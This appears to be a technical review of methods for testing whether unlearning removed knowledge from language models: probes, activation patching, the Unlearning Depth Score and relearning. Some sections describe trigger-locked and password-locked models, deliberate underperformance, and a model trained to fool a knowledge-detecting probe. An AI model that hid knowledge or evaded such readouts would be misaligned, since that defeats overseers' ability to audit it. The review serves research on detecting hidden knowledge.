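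In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) compare an unlearned language model with one that never learned the facts. They trained a small transformer to memorise nine secrets, then trained it to imitate a teacher that had never seen them. The student's probability of reciting a secret fell to about 0.00003, and its performance on other text matched the teacher's. A probe for memorised text still scored 0.922 on the student, compared with 0.661 on the teacher. If the probe scored 1.000 on the original model, as it seems to have done, the residue score is 0.77. The student evidently kept a trace of what it had memorised, though a probe can detect memorisation without recovering the secret itself.

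### A guilty knowledge test for models

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the kind of test that Bauer gave his patient. The Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) presents a question with the correct answer and several decoys, then measures which answer the model's hidden states mark as correct. The score doesn't depend on which answer the model chooses.

PIR reads the hidden state at the last token of each option. It first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each of these, Dingeto subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the correct one. The average of these differences is the recognition direction, w:

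w = average over known questions of (x_correct − average of x_wrong)

Each option j in a new question then gets a score:

r_j = x_j · w

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The highest-scoring option is the one the model recognises.

Suppose again that hidden states have two numbers, and that there are two known questions. In one, the correct option is at (3, 1) and the wrong ones average (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). In the other, the correct option is at (2, 4) and the wrong ones average (2, 2), a difference of (0, 2). Then w is (1, 1). A new question asks for Carmen Montenegro's genre:

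| Option | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Historical fiction | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Crime | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Fantasy | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Romance | (1, 0) | 1 |

If the model answers "romance", PIR still picks out historical fiction. Dingeto uses the difference between the two scores, 3 − 1 = 2, as a warning that the model may contain information its answer doesn't reveal.

A probe like this has little chance to learn the forgotten answers, because w comes from other questions. Training on ten known questions was enough for it to find gemma-2-9b's hidden answer in 82 per cent of cases.

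Dingeto tested models that hide answers and models that had unlearned them. A password-locked model answers properly only if the prompt contains a password. Circuit-breaking disrupts a model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful content. The comparison column gives PIR's accuracy on questions that the model could not reliably answer in the first place:

| Model | Accuracy on known questions | Accuracy on unknown questions |
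|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| gemma-2-9b after RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

Dingeto gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for models trained or altered to hide answers, but this excludes the model that imitated a weaker one, where PIR found the hidden answer only 63 per cent of the time. Even so, all the models that hide answers score far above the level for unknown questions, while the two RMU models score at about that level.

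With the unknown questions as the baseline, gemma-2-9b's residue score after RMU is (0.39 − 0.35) / (0.85 − 0.35), or 0.08. The 0.39 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.49, so the residue could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.28. The unknown questions are also an imperfect substitute for a retain-only model. The original model failed them, so they are probably harder, and a model trained without the hazardous data might guess more of the easier ones correctly.

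PIR also lost accuracy on subjects outside the unlearning target. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, PIR's accuracy fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity questions, from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology, and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Dingeto also tested whether the recognition direction affects the answers. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made gemma-2-9b choose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. The model therefore makes some use of this direction. By contrast, when Rupa and Andy removed the direction used by their probe for memorised text at one layer, the probe became much weaker there, but the model could still recite the text almost as well. Activation patching tests this kind of influence more directly by moving hidden states from one model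 to another.

### A model trained to defeat the readout

PIR can fail even when the model has kept its knowledge. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly when a trigger was present, to answer wrongly without it, and to make the correct option's hidden state score no higher than the others when the trigger was absent. A setting λ controlled how much weight the training gave to this last goal:

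| λ | Correct answers with the trigger | PIR without the trigger | PIR on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.24 | – | – |

At λ = 2, PIR would have classed the knowledge as erased, although the model still answered 71 per cent of the questions once the trigger appeared. A more powerful linear probe and a non-linear probe did no better, both scoring between 0.30 and 0.35 without the trigger.

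The model's answers alone showed that the knowledge was still in the model. Without the trigger, it was right only 11 per cent of the time, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it must have been computing the right answer internally in order to avoid it.

Dingeto reported that a readout fixed in advance could detect the knowledge despite this training, but has since retracted the claim. The readout scored 0.681 when the test included the questions used to fit it and 0.367 when it did not.

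Unlearning methods don't normally train against PIR, but some train against probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose one, PARS, which raises the error of probes on several layers during unlearning. For the stag party question, the model's output was 2012 and the probe on layer 28 produced an irrelevant phrase. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but in their results PARS scores 13.0 on it, against 26.7 for the original model. With 64 sampled answers, the scores were 73.7 and 84.3.

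PARS also produced an extreme result on a test that uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Lower scores indicate that the text is less likely to have been included. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The paper counts this as a success, but it looks more like over-unlearning, because a retain-only model would be unlikely to score so low on ordinary biographies.

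### Why readouts disagree about RMU

RMU's developers also trained a linear probe to choose among the four options on half of WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, then tested it on the other half. At every layer, it did only slightly better than guessing. PIR's results for gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this. In tests with the generative probes, however, RMU leaked more hazardous knowledge than NPO or SimNPO, even though it scored lowest of the three on the multiple-choice questions (31.2 per cent, against 42.5 and 41.6).

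On Zephyr-7B, the model used for WMDP, a generative probe has about 131 million weights, compared with about 16,000 for a linear probe with four outputs. Both are linear, so the generative probe can't detect patterns that every linear probe would miss, but it can fit many more details, including small differences between hidden states.

Such differences matter because RMU pushes the hidden states for all hazardous text towards one vector. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that a father was a florist and a mother a game developer. If the hidden states for both parents reached the target exactly, the later layers would have to produce the same answer for both, and no probe at that layer could distinguish them. If the states only came close to the target, a large probe might distinguish them even if a small one could not.

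The two kinds of test also require different things of the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues think multiple-choice tests find less knowledge than free-text tests because the ranking of the options is disturbed. But their WMDP grades give partial credit, which a probe trained on hundreds of hazardous answers could earn by learning the right style and topic without the specific fact.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* provides evidence against their argument. The small project altered the hidden states of a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with RMU, and the model's multiple-choice score rose sharply. Only 40 per cent of the model's explanations for its newly correct answers supported those answers. Multiple-choice tests can therefore show more recovery than free text does, but they would have to show less to explain the disagreement over RMU.

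Differences in experimental settings explain some of the disagreement, because RMU doesn't work in all of them. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU experiment, the RMU model scored 96.7 with 64 sampled answers, higher than the original model's 84.3. The probe's success there is unsurprising, because anyone could have obtained those facts by asking repeatedly. When Rupa and Andy applied RMU to the small model Pythia-70M, its ability to recite memorised text barely changed. We can learn little from either result about RMU when it works as intended, as it did on Zephyr.

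The choice of model probably matters more. Dingeto also tested Zephyr after RMU, and PIR's accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.46. The paper gives no baseline for Zephyr, but PIR scored between 0.28 and 0.40 on unknown questions in other models. Using that range as the baseline puts Zephyr's residue score between 0.12 and 0.29, which includes the 0.16 from its direct answers to the biosecurity questions. On Zephyr, the one model that all three groups probed, PIR and the generative probes both found incomplete removal, and they differ mainly in how much remaining knowledge they found.

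Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that RMU adds a lot of noise to Zephyr's hidden states on hazardous prompts, and that removing the noise restores some of the lost knowledge but not all. A probe's result would then depend on how much the noise affects it. Partial removal fits all these findings better than complete erasure or concealment alone. Estimating how much knowledge remains would require running PIR and the generative probes on the same RMU model, and on a model that never had the knowledge.

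### Probes that know too much or see too little

A strong probe may learn the answers from its training examples. The generative probe for Llama-3.2-1B has about 263 million weights and was trained on 320 questions about 20 authors. Testing it on different questions helps only if they concern different facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't say whether they kept each author's questions together when they divided the forget set. If a training answer describes one of Montenegro's historical novels, the probe may learn to connect her name with historical fiction and then answer a test question about her genre, even if the model's hidden state identifies only her name.

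Holding out all the questions about some authors would prevent this. Another check is to give each author someone else's biography and train the same probe on the false answers. Teaching PH true and false names follows the same logic. If the probe does as well on held-out questions about the false biographies as on the true ones, it is learning the facts from its own training data. Rupa and Andy used a simpler version and shuffled the labels of the training examples. They also ran their test on an untrained Pythia-70M. The gap they interpret as a sign of memorisation was 0.323 in the trained model and 0.188 in the untrained one, so more than half of it could come from the network's structure alone.

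A weak probe has the opposite problem and can miss information that is present. In the two-number example, a probe fitted to the original model might read Montenegro's genre from y. If unlearning moved that information to x, this probe would miss it, but a new probe fitted to the unlearned model would easily find it.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a similar result. A new probe still distinguished two kinds of prompt in the unlearned models with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent before unlearning. But at one late layer, the average position of one kind of prompt along the original direction had moved from +176 to −171 in one model and from +210 to −126 in the other. A probe with a fixed direction and cut-off would have misclassified those prompts.

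A probe's accuracy can also be misleadingly low because its answers are reversed. Rupa and Andy trained a model so that a probe could no longer detect whether a text was memorised. A new probe on the last layer then scored 0.000, but this was not evidence of complete erasure. The probe had put every test passage in the wrong one of two groups, so reversing its answers would have given a perfect score. For tests with two possible answers, they therefore recommend reporting the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy, whichever is larger. Guessing scores above 0.5 on average on this measure, so the result should be compared with one from shuffled labels.

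A layer can also hold information in a form that a linear probe can't read, even though a probe at the next layer can. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the directions that marked the digit 3 from one layer of their classifier, a linear probe at that layer explained only 1.4 per cent of the difference between 3 and the other digits, but a probe at the next layer explained 46 per cent.

Fixed and new probes make different errors, so using both helps to interpret the results. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe only on rules that a model should keep, then tests it on deleted ones. Like PIR, that probe can't learn the deleted content, but it works only if the model represents both kinds of content in the same way. *Cascade* (2026) compares a probe trained on the original TOFU model and then frozen with one trained afresh on each unlearned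 model. Its probes only separate forget-set answers from retain-set answers, but the same comparison would work for individual facts:

| Fixed probe on the unlearned model | New probe on the unlearned model | New probe on the retain-only model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The fact is still there in its original form |
| Low | High | Low | The fact is still there but has moved |
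| Low | High | High | The new probe learned or inferred the fact |
| Low | Low | Low | The fact is absent, or neither probe can read it |

The comparison has to cover every layer, because a fact may be readable at some and not at others. PIR detected gemma-2-9b's hidden answers best at layer 24 of 43 and hardly at all near the output. But reporting only the best layer makes a high score by chance more likely. In one of Rupa and Andy's tests, which used few passages, a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 0.929 on its best layer in about one run in 20. The retain-only model and the shuffled-label probes should therefore also be scored on their best layer, chosen from the same layers as the unlearned model's.

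## Swapping activations between models to find what was changed

Even with all of these controls, a probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model could still use it to answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both in a vision model they trained to count squares and rectangles. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the hidden state of a single object with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that state with one from an image with a different number of objects didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet the same replacement made the model give the other image's count.

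*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. Removing features that both a probe and the model used changed the model's output much more than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

Activation patching tests what information a model can use. Researchers studying unlearning usually run two models on the same question and copy hidden states, or parts of the calculation that produces them, from one to the other. The model that supplies them is the donor, and the model that finishes the calculation is the receiver. What researchers can conclude from a correct answer depends on which model is the donor and which is the receiver.

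### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

Hong and colleagues provided early evidence that unlearning by further training mostly changes how a model retrieves a fact. They chose ten well-known subjects for each of two models with about 7 billion weights, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. The subjects included Star Wars for Llama and diabetes for OLMo. They used two methods to unlearn the subjects, with text from the models' pretraining data or an open copy of it. The first was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a term that protects other knowledge. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another.

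Next, they asked each unlearned model ten questions about the subject while restoring one part of it to its original state, five neighbouring layers at a time. They restored the MLP's values, the coefficients that select those values, or the output of attention. Their recovery score compares the model's scores for every possible next token with the original model's, over 30 tokens:

recovery = 1 − (squared error after restoring / squared error before restoring)

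A recovery of 0 means the restoration brought the model no closer to the original, and 1 means the two models now give identical scores.

| Part restored | Best recovery | Best recovery with the other parts held in their unlearned state |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention output | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (Llama) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
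| Coefficients and attention output | Above 0.9 | – |

The last column is included because restoring attention in one layer also changes what later layers receive, which repairs some of their coefficients. When Hong and colleagues prevented this, attention contributed little. Restoring the coefficients of the last two or three layers was enough to reach 0.8.

Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the knowledge in the values and change how the model retrieves it. This matches the simplified picture in which training pushes a coefficient m towards zero and leaves the value v alone. It also suggests that unlearning should disturb other answers, since every answer passes through the last layers. In a further test with four methods, answers to unrelated questions drifted from the original model's along with answers about the target subject. But the test measured drift by word overlap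 with the original answers, so a correct answer in different words would also count as drift.

The result for the values is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unlearned model's coefficients were still selecting them. Suppose a fact originally had a coefficient of 1 and a value of 10, so that it contributed 10 to the output. Unlearning cuts the coefficient to 0.01 and also destroys half the value:

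| Part restored | Contribution to the output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0 |
| Value | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Coefficient | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 |

Restoring the value achieves almost nothing here, even though unlearning had badly damaged it. Restoring the coefficient scores 0.75 even though half the value is still missing, because the score is calculated from squared errors. For the same reason, a score of 0.8 means the typical error is still about 45 per cent of its earlier size.

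A more direct check is to look at the values. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), which has the same first author, converted values into the words they make more likely. Lee and colleagues report that it found traces of the knowledge persisted after unlearning.

### The donor problem

Recovery from coefficients may also be high because the coefficients came from the original model while it was answering the same question, and so carried the answer with them. If the original model retrieves Carmen Montenegro's genre in a middle layer, the coefficients in the last layers may do little more than select values that make the word "historical" more likely. Any model trained on English has such values, including one whose training data never mentioned Montenegro.

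Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, demonstrated the problem with Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU. They gave a retain-only model each question and the true answer up to a certain token, and checked whether it predicted the next one. It predicted 61 per cent of tokens correctly, presumably because many were ordinary words that followed from the sentence so far. When the researchers replaced its hidden state at the current position with the original model's state from the same layer, it predicted every token correctly.

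A swap at the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed, because only the conversion into word scores remains. The swap often worked from an earlier layer too, which is more informative. That layer varied widely from token to token, but from there onwards, a single hidden state from the original model contained enough to produce the answer in a model that had never learned it.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a vision model with general pretraining, trained it to classify ten kinds of image, and made it forget birds with each of 12 unlearning methods. They identified the features in its hidden states that were most specific to birds, then shifted those features in each unlearned model in the direction of the original model's values, by ten times the difference between the two. Most of the methods had left the model unable to recognise birds, and the shift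 restored recognition in most of those cases.

One of the 12 methods went back to the pretrained model and trained it again without birds. This model's accuracy on birds also rose, from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model still had bird features from pretraining. That could explain the recovery, but so could a strong enough bird signal from the donor. Either way, since the retrained model recovers almost completely, recovery in the other models is poor evidence that their unlearning left behind anything more than retraining did. One method that resets some layers stayed at 0 per cent throughout, which may only mean that the new layers couldn't use the signal.

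The remedy is to patch the same states into a retain-only model and count only the recovery beyond what occurs in that model. Hong and colleagues did not run this control. For subjects like Star Wars, it would have required repeating the model's pretraining without that material, but it would be practical on TOFU.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that part of the unlearned knowledge can be reached without a donor, so the donor problem doesn't mean that all recovered knowledge comes from the donor.

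### The Unlearning Depth Score

The Unlearning Depth Score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in May 2026, patches in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original. If the unlearned model's hidden states still contain the fact, the original model should be able to finish the answer from them. If they don't, the true answer should become less likely.

The researchers give the model a question and its true answer, such as a sentence ending "writes in the genre of historical fiction". They measure only the probability of "historical fiction", since any fluent model could predict much of the rest. They give the model the true words before each token, so it can't avoid the question by refusing.

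They then patch one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the answer, and measure how far the answer's log probability falls:

drop = average over the answer's tokens of (log P in the original model − log P after patching)

The calculation has two stages:

1. The donor is the retain-only model. The drop at each layer shows how much difference it makes to replace the original's hidden states with those of a model that never learned the fact. Layers with a drop of 0.05 or less don't count towards the score.
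2. The donor is the unlearned model, with everything else the same.

The ratio for each remaining layer is the stage 2 drop divided by the stage 1 drop, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The depth score is the average of these ratios, weighted by the stage 1 drops so layers where the fact matters more count for more. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is erased to the retain-only level.

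The figures below are rounded from three layers of a real case:

| Layer | Stage 1 drop | Stage 2 drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 15 (the last) | 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Weighting each ratio by its stage 1 drop gives back the stage 2 drop, so when no ratio needs limiting, the score is just one total divided by the other:

depth score = (0.09 + 0.30 + 0.44) / (0.8 + 1.3 + 1.7) = 0.83 / 3.8 ≈ 0.22

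On the residue scale this is about 0.78, so most of the knowledge remains. At the last layer, swapping in the retain-only model's states cut the average probability of each answer token to 18 per cent of its original level (e^−1.7), while swapping in the unlearned model's states cut it only to 64 per cent (e^−0.44).

A TOFU score is the average over all the questions. To check it, Lee and colleagues scored Llama models trained without part of the forget set. At the smallest size, 1 billion weights, a model trained without 10 per cent of the forget set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. The retain-only model scores 1.00 by definition.

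### Where patching and a fixed readout disagree

The three layers in the example come from a model trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, "historical fiction". The model's depth score over all the layers that count was 0.21. Lee and colleagues compared this with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer directly into word scores, skipping the remaining layers. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80 on the same scale.

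The two tests differ most in the middle of the model. At layer 13, the logit lens gave a drop of 0.93 for the retain-only model and 2.47 for the unlearned one, as if the unlearned model contained less knowledge of the genre than the retain-only model. When the researchers patched the same layer into the original model, the drops were 1.30 and 0.30, respectively. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the hidden states into a form that a fixed readout couldn't decode but the original model's later layers could still process. The two tests agree exactly at the last layer, where the logit lens has no later layers to skip.

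That last layer also suggests a much simpler way to find the fact, which is to type the start of the answer and let the unlearned model finish it. The patched state there goes straight to the word scores, so the result should be close to what the unlearned model would output. Given the answer as far as "writes in the genre of", the unlearned model would probably continue with "historical fiction" almost as readily as the original, because it had learned only to avoid starting the answer.

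The same point may explain a result from another model, which was trained to reply "I don't know" to every forget-set question. Its depth score was 0.62 for yes-or-no answers but between 0.025 and 0.049 for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers, but has no such relation to a name.

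But the yes-or-no questions also differ in which part of the answer is measured. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, where the model has learned to begin its refusal. A person's name comes after words such as "The author's full name is", past the point where the model would have refused. The higher score could therefore reflect the position of the answer rather than deeper forgetting. Putting a few neutral words before "yes" would test this.

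### How well the score separates knowledge from ignorance

Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget set and 30 on data that did not, then checked how well each metric told the two groups apart. Each result is the probability that a random model from the first group appears more knowledgeable on that metric than a random model from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The depth score reached 0.971, the truth ratio 0.947 and the logit lens 0.927, but a measure of the overall similarity between two models' hidden states reached only 0.648.

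They then used 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods, to test whether each metric stayed stable when they stored a model's weights at lower precision or briefly retrained it on the forget set. The depth score again ranked first, at 0.932 out of 1. The truth ratio fell to 0.379 because retraining changed it so much.

The 0.971 comes only from the first comparison, in which none of the 60 models had unlearned anything. It shows that the score separates models that know something from models that never learned it. The evidence that the score can also detect knowledge hidden by unlearning comes mainly from individual cases like the one above. The depth score also benefits from using a retain-only model as its reference, but this can't fully explain its lead, because seven other metrics had the same advantage and scored between 0.65 and 0.93.

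A cut-off of 0.77 separated the two groups of models best. Few of the unlearning methods reached it, even with the settings that did best on the usual measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability:

| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL (trains the model on its own predictions with the true token weakened) | 0.871 |
| AltPO (trains a preference for plausible false answers) | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
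| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.686 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.251 |

These scores depend on the settings as well as the method. When Lee and colleagues included the depth score in choosing the settings, they picked a higher learning rate for NPO, and its score rose by 0.199, which would take it past the cut-off.

### When the receiver knows the answer

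Patching into the original model avoids the donor problem but creates the reverse problem, because the receiving model already contains the fact. Kim and colleagues point out that its later layers may fill in the answer. The depth score replaces hidden states only at the positions where the model predicts the answer. Attention in later layers can still use the original model's states for the question, including the author's name, to retrieve the fact again.

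The "historical fiction" case suggests that this happens. Patching the retain-only model's states into the original model at the first few layers did not meaningfully change the answer, although the retain-only model had never learned it. The original model's remaining layers were evidently enough to recover the genre.

Stage 1 corrects for much of this, since the retain-only model's states get the same help from the original model. But the help may not be equally effective. A retain-only model's states often point to a specific wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the retain-only model answered "Anaya Jehangir" instead of "Hina Ameen" when asked for the name of a geologist born in Karachi. The original model would have to override that wrong name. If an unlearned model's states pointed to no name at all, they might be easier to correct, and the drop would be smaller even if no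 knowledge remained.

The last layer offers a check because the original model has no later layers to fill in the answer. In the "historical fiction" case, the ratio at that layer was 0.25 and the overall score was 0.21, so help from the original model can't account for the low score. A low overall score with a ratio near 1 at the last layer would be much harder to interpret.

The two directions of patching, and a third that avoids both problems, compare as follows:

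| Donor | Receiver | Other source of a correct answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unlearned (Hong and colleagues) | The donor brings it | Patch the original into the retain-only model |
| Unlearned | Original (the depth score) | The receiver fills it in | Patch the retain-only model into the original |
| Unlearned | Retain-only | Guessing or inference | Run the retain-only model without a patch |

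In the third arrangement, the receiver is the retain-only model, which never learned the fact, so any improvement in its answers has to come from the unlearned model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the retain-only model predicted 61 per cent of tokens unaided and 100 per cent with the original model's states. If it reached 72 per cent with an unlearned model's states, the residue score would be (72 − 61) / (100 − 61), or 0.28. A lack of improvement would be less conclusive, because unlearning might have put the fact into a form that the retain-only model can't process.

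### Other limits of patching

A patched model is in a state that neither model would reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of patching often produce hidden states unlike the receiver's natural ones. The receiver might then reach the right answer through computations it doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked whether successful patches depended on activity outside a model's normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent did. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful patches on a grammar task did, but only with a method that searches for an effective patch while avoiding the part of the hidden state that normally carries the information. Copying a whole hidden state looks safer. However, Liu and Chen patched within a single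 model at a time, and patches between two models with different training could depend on abnormal activity more often. Their check can also miss unusual combinations of individually normal activity.

The depth score also requires a retain-only model. Without one, researchers can still run stage 2 and average the drops. This average ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (a rank correlation of 0.994), so it works for choosing between methods. But it can't show whether even the best model has forgotten enough, because there is no baseline from a model that never learned the facts.

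All the published scores are for short factual answers from TOFU, such as a name, a place or a genre. It is unclear how to apply the method to knowledge that takes a paragraph to express, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, because no single phrase is the answer and a model could word it in many ways.

Over-unlearning can look like complete success because the score caps ratios at 1. If the stage 1 drop is 1.7 and the stage 2 drop is 5, the ratio is 2.9 but counts as 1. A model whose hidden states are mostly noise could therefore get the maximum score. Lee and colleagues also recommend checking general ability, which would catch a broadly damaged model but not one that is abnormal only on the forget set. Reporting the uncapped ratios would reveal both.

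A high depth score doesn't guarantee privacy either. UNDIAL had the highest depth score of the eight methods, but it scored only 0.091 on tests of whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was in the training data. A score of 1 on these tests means that the unlearned model reveals no more than the retain-only model.

The direction of patching also determines which kind of surviving knowledge a test can detect. The depth score measures what an unlearned model still retrieves, so, like a readout, it misses a value whose key no longer matches anything. Restoring the coefficients, as Hong and colleagues did, can activate such a value. With a retain-only control, this could show that the fact is still in the weights.

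## Retraining an unlearned model to see how fast the knowledge returns

Retraining can also recover a stored value whose key no longer matches any input, because a few training steps may repair the key even if nobody knows where it is. The evidence is the savings, which is how much less training the model needs to learn the fact than a model that never knew it.

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this way of measuring memory in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula as:

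savings = (L − Lₜ) / L

L is the time he needed to learn a list at first, and Lₜ is the time he needed to relearn it after a delay of t. A list that took 20 minutes to learn and 10 minutes to relearn gives savings of 0.5, even if he couldn't recall a single syllable before relearning it.

A model has no obvious value for L, because it learned the forgotten facts alongside many others and usually under different training settings. Researchers can measure L on the retain-only model instead, which makes the savings equal to the residue score for relearning.

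### Testing facts that the retraining left out

A stricter test than timing how fast the model relearns is to retrain it on some of the forgotten facts and ask about the others. People can recover forgotten knowledge this way. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which participants learned the letter positions on a nonstandard keyboard and later forgot some of them. Relearning some of the positions also improved their memory of the rest.

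The stricter test works only if the two groups of facts are independent. A model retrained on the titles of Carmen Montenegro's novels might infer that she writes historical fiction, even if its earlier training never mentioned her. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore require facts that nobody could realistically guess from the other facts and the rest of the training data. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Researchers can check for independence by taking a model that never learned either group and training it on the first. If the groups are independent, its score on the second should not rise.

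Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of facts. Three came from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions on many subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. The fourth consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model. They made the model unlearn five groups of 157 facts from each set, retrained it on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

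For the three sets from the original training, models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but stayed below 35 per cent with the other two methods.

These percentages are ratios of raw accuracy, so they aren't corrected for guessing. If the original model's accuracy was 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 62 per cent. With chance at 25 per cent, the residue score is 0.81. The correction matters more for the birthdays, where a model that had never learned any of them reached up to 31.2 per cent after the retraining. If the original model's accuracy was about 98 per cent, as a similar model's was in another of their experiments, a recovery rate of 35 per cent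 would mean an accuracy of about 34 per cent and a residue score of only 0.05, so retraining found almost nothing left after those two methods.

The birthdays might still have been in the weights without the test detecting them. Deeb and Roger therefore checked whether retraining could recover birthdays they knew were in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left whatever the first half had stored intact. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent. Retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. The test can evidently detect hidden facts of this kind, at least when the later layers hide them.

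Deeb and Roger suspect that a short final round of training changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easier to reverse. Models learn TOFU's biographies in such a round too, so an unlearning method that removes the biographies may fail to remove knowledge learned in a model's main training.

### Retraining on related or similar text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on text that mentioned only one book by each, to see whether it would name their other books. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the retraining text mentioned "Promise by the Seine", and the missing title was "Le Petit Sultan". Before retraining, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 15 steps it still gave a nonsense title, after 30 it gave the right one, and after 48 it answered "Promise by the River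 Algiers", so a test only at the end of the run would have missed the recovery.

The researchers also trained an ordinary copy of Phi-1.5, which had never seen the biographies, on the same text, and it produced none of the missing titles. The unlearned model's success rate was 40 per cent after 30 steps, 30 per cent after 48 and 20 per cent after 60. Ten authors is a small sample, but "Le Petit Sultan" is very hard to guess, so the model must have kept some trace of it.

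Their result for WMDP is weaker evidence. Retraining on general public information about the topics raised the average quality of one model's answers from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10, as judged by another language model. But one of the unlearned models wrote broken sentences before the retraining, and almost any clear text on biology might have fixed that. A comparison model that lacked the hazardous knowledge would have shown how much of the improvement came from better writing.

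Hu and colleagues then varied how strongly two names were linked by training Llama-2-7B on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared one, three, five or seven times. They applied unlearning to the lists, then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps, the model completed the pair in 0 per cent of tests if the pair had appeared once in the lists, 23 per cent if three times, 97 per cent if five times and 100 per cent if seven times. Retraining on women's names instead restored the pair in 20 per cent of tests, and even gibberish restored it in 9 per cent.

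Retraining on questions with the same sentence form may restore forgotten facts better than retraining on the same subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give their full names from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, while the other asked for the full names of different authors whom the model was supposed to remember. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set recovered no names, while the second recovered some after a few updates.

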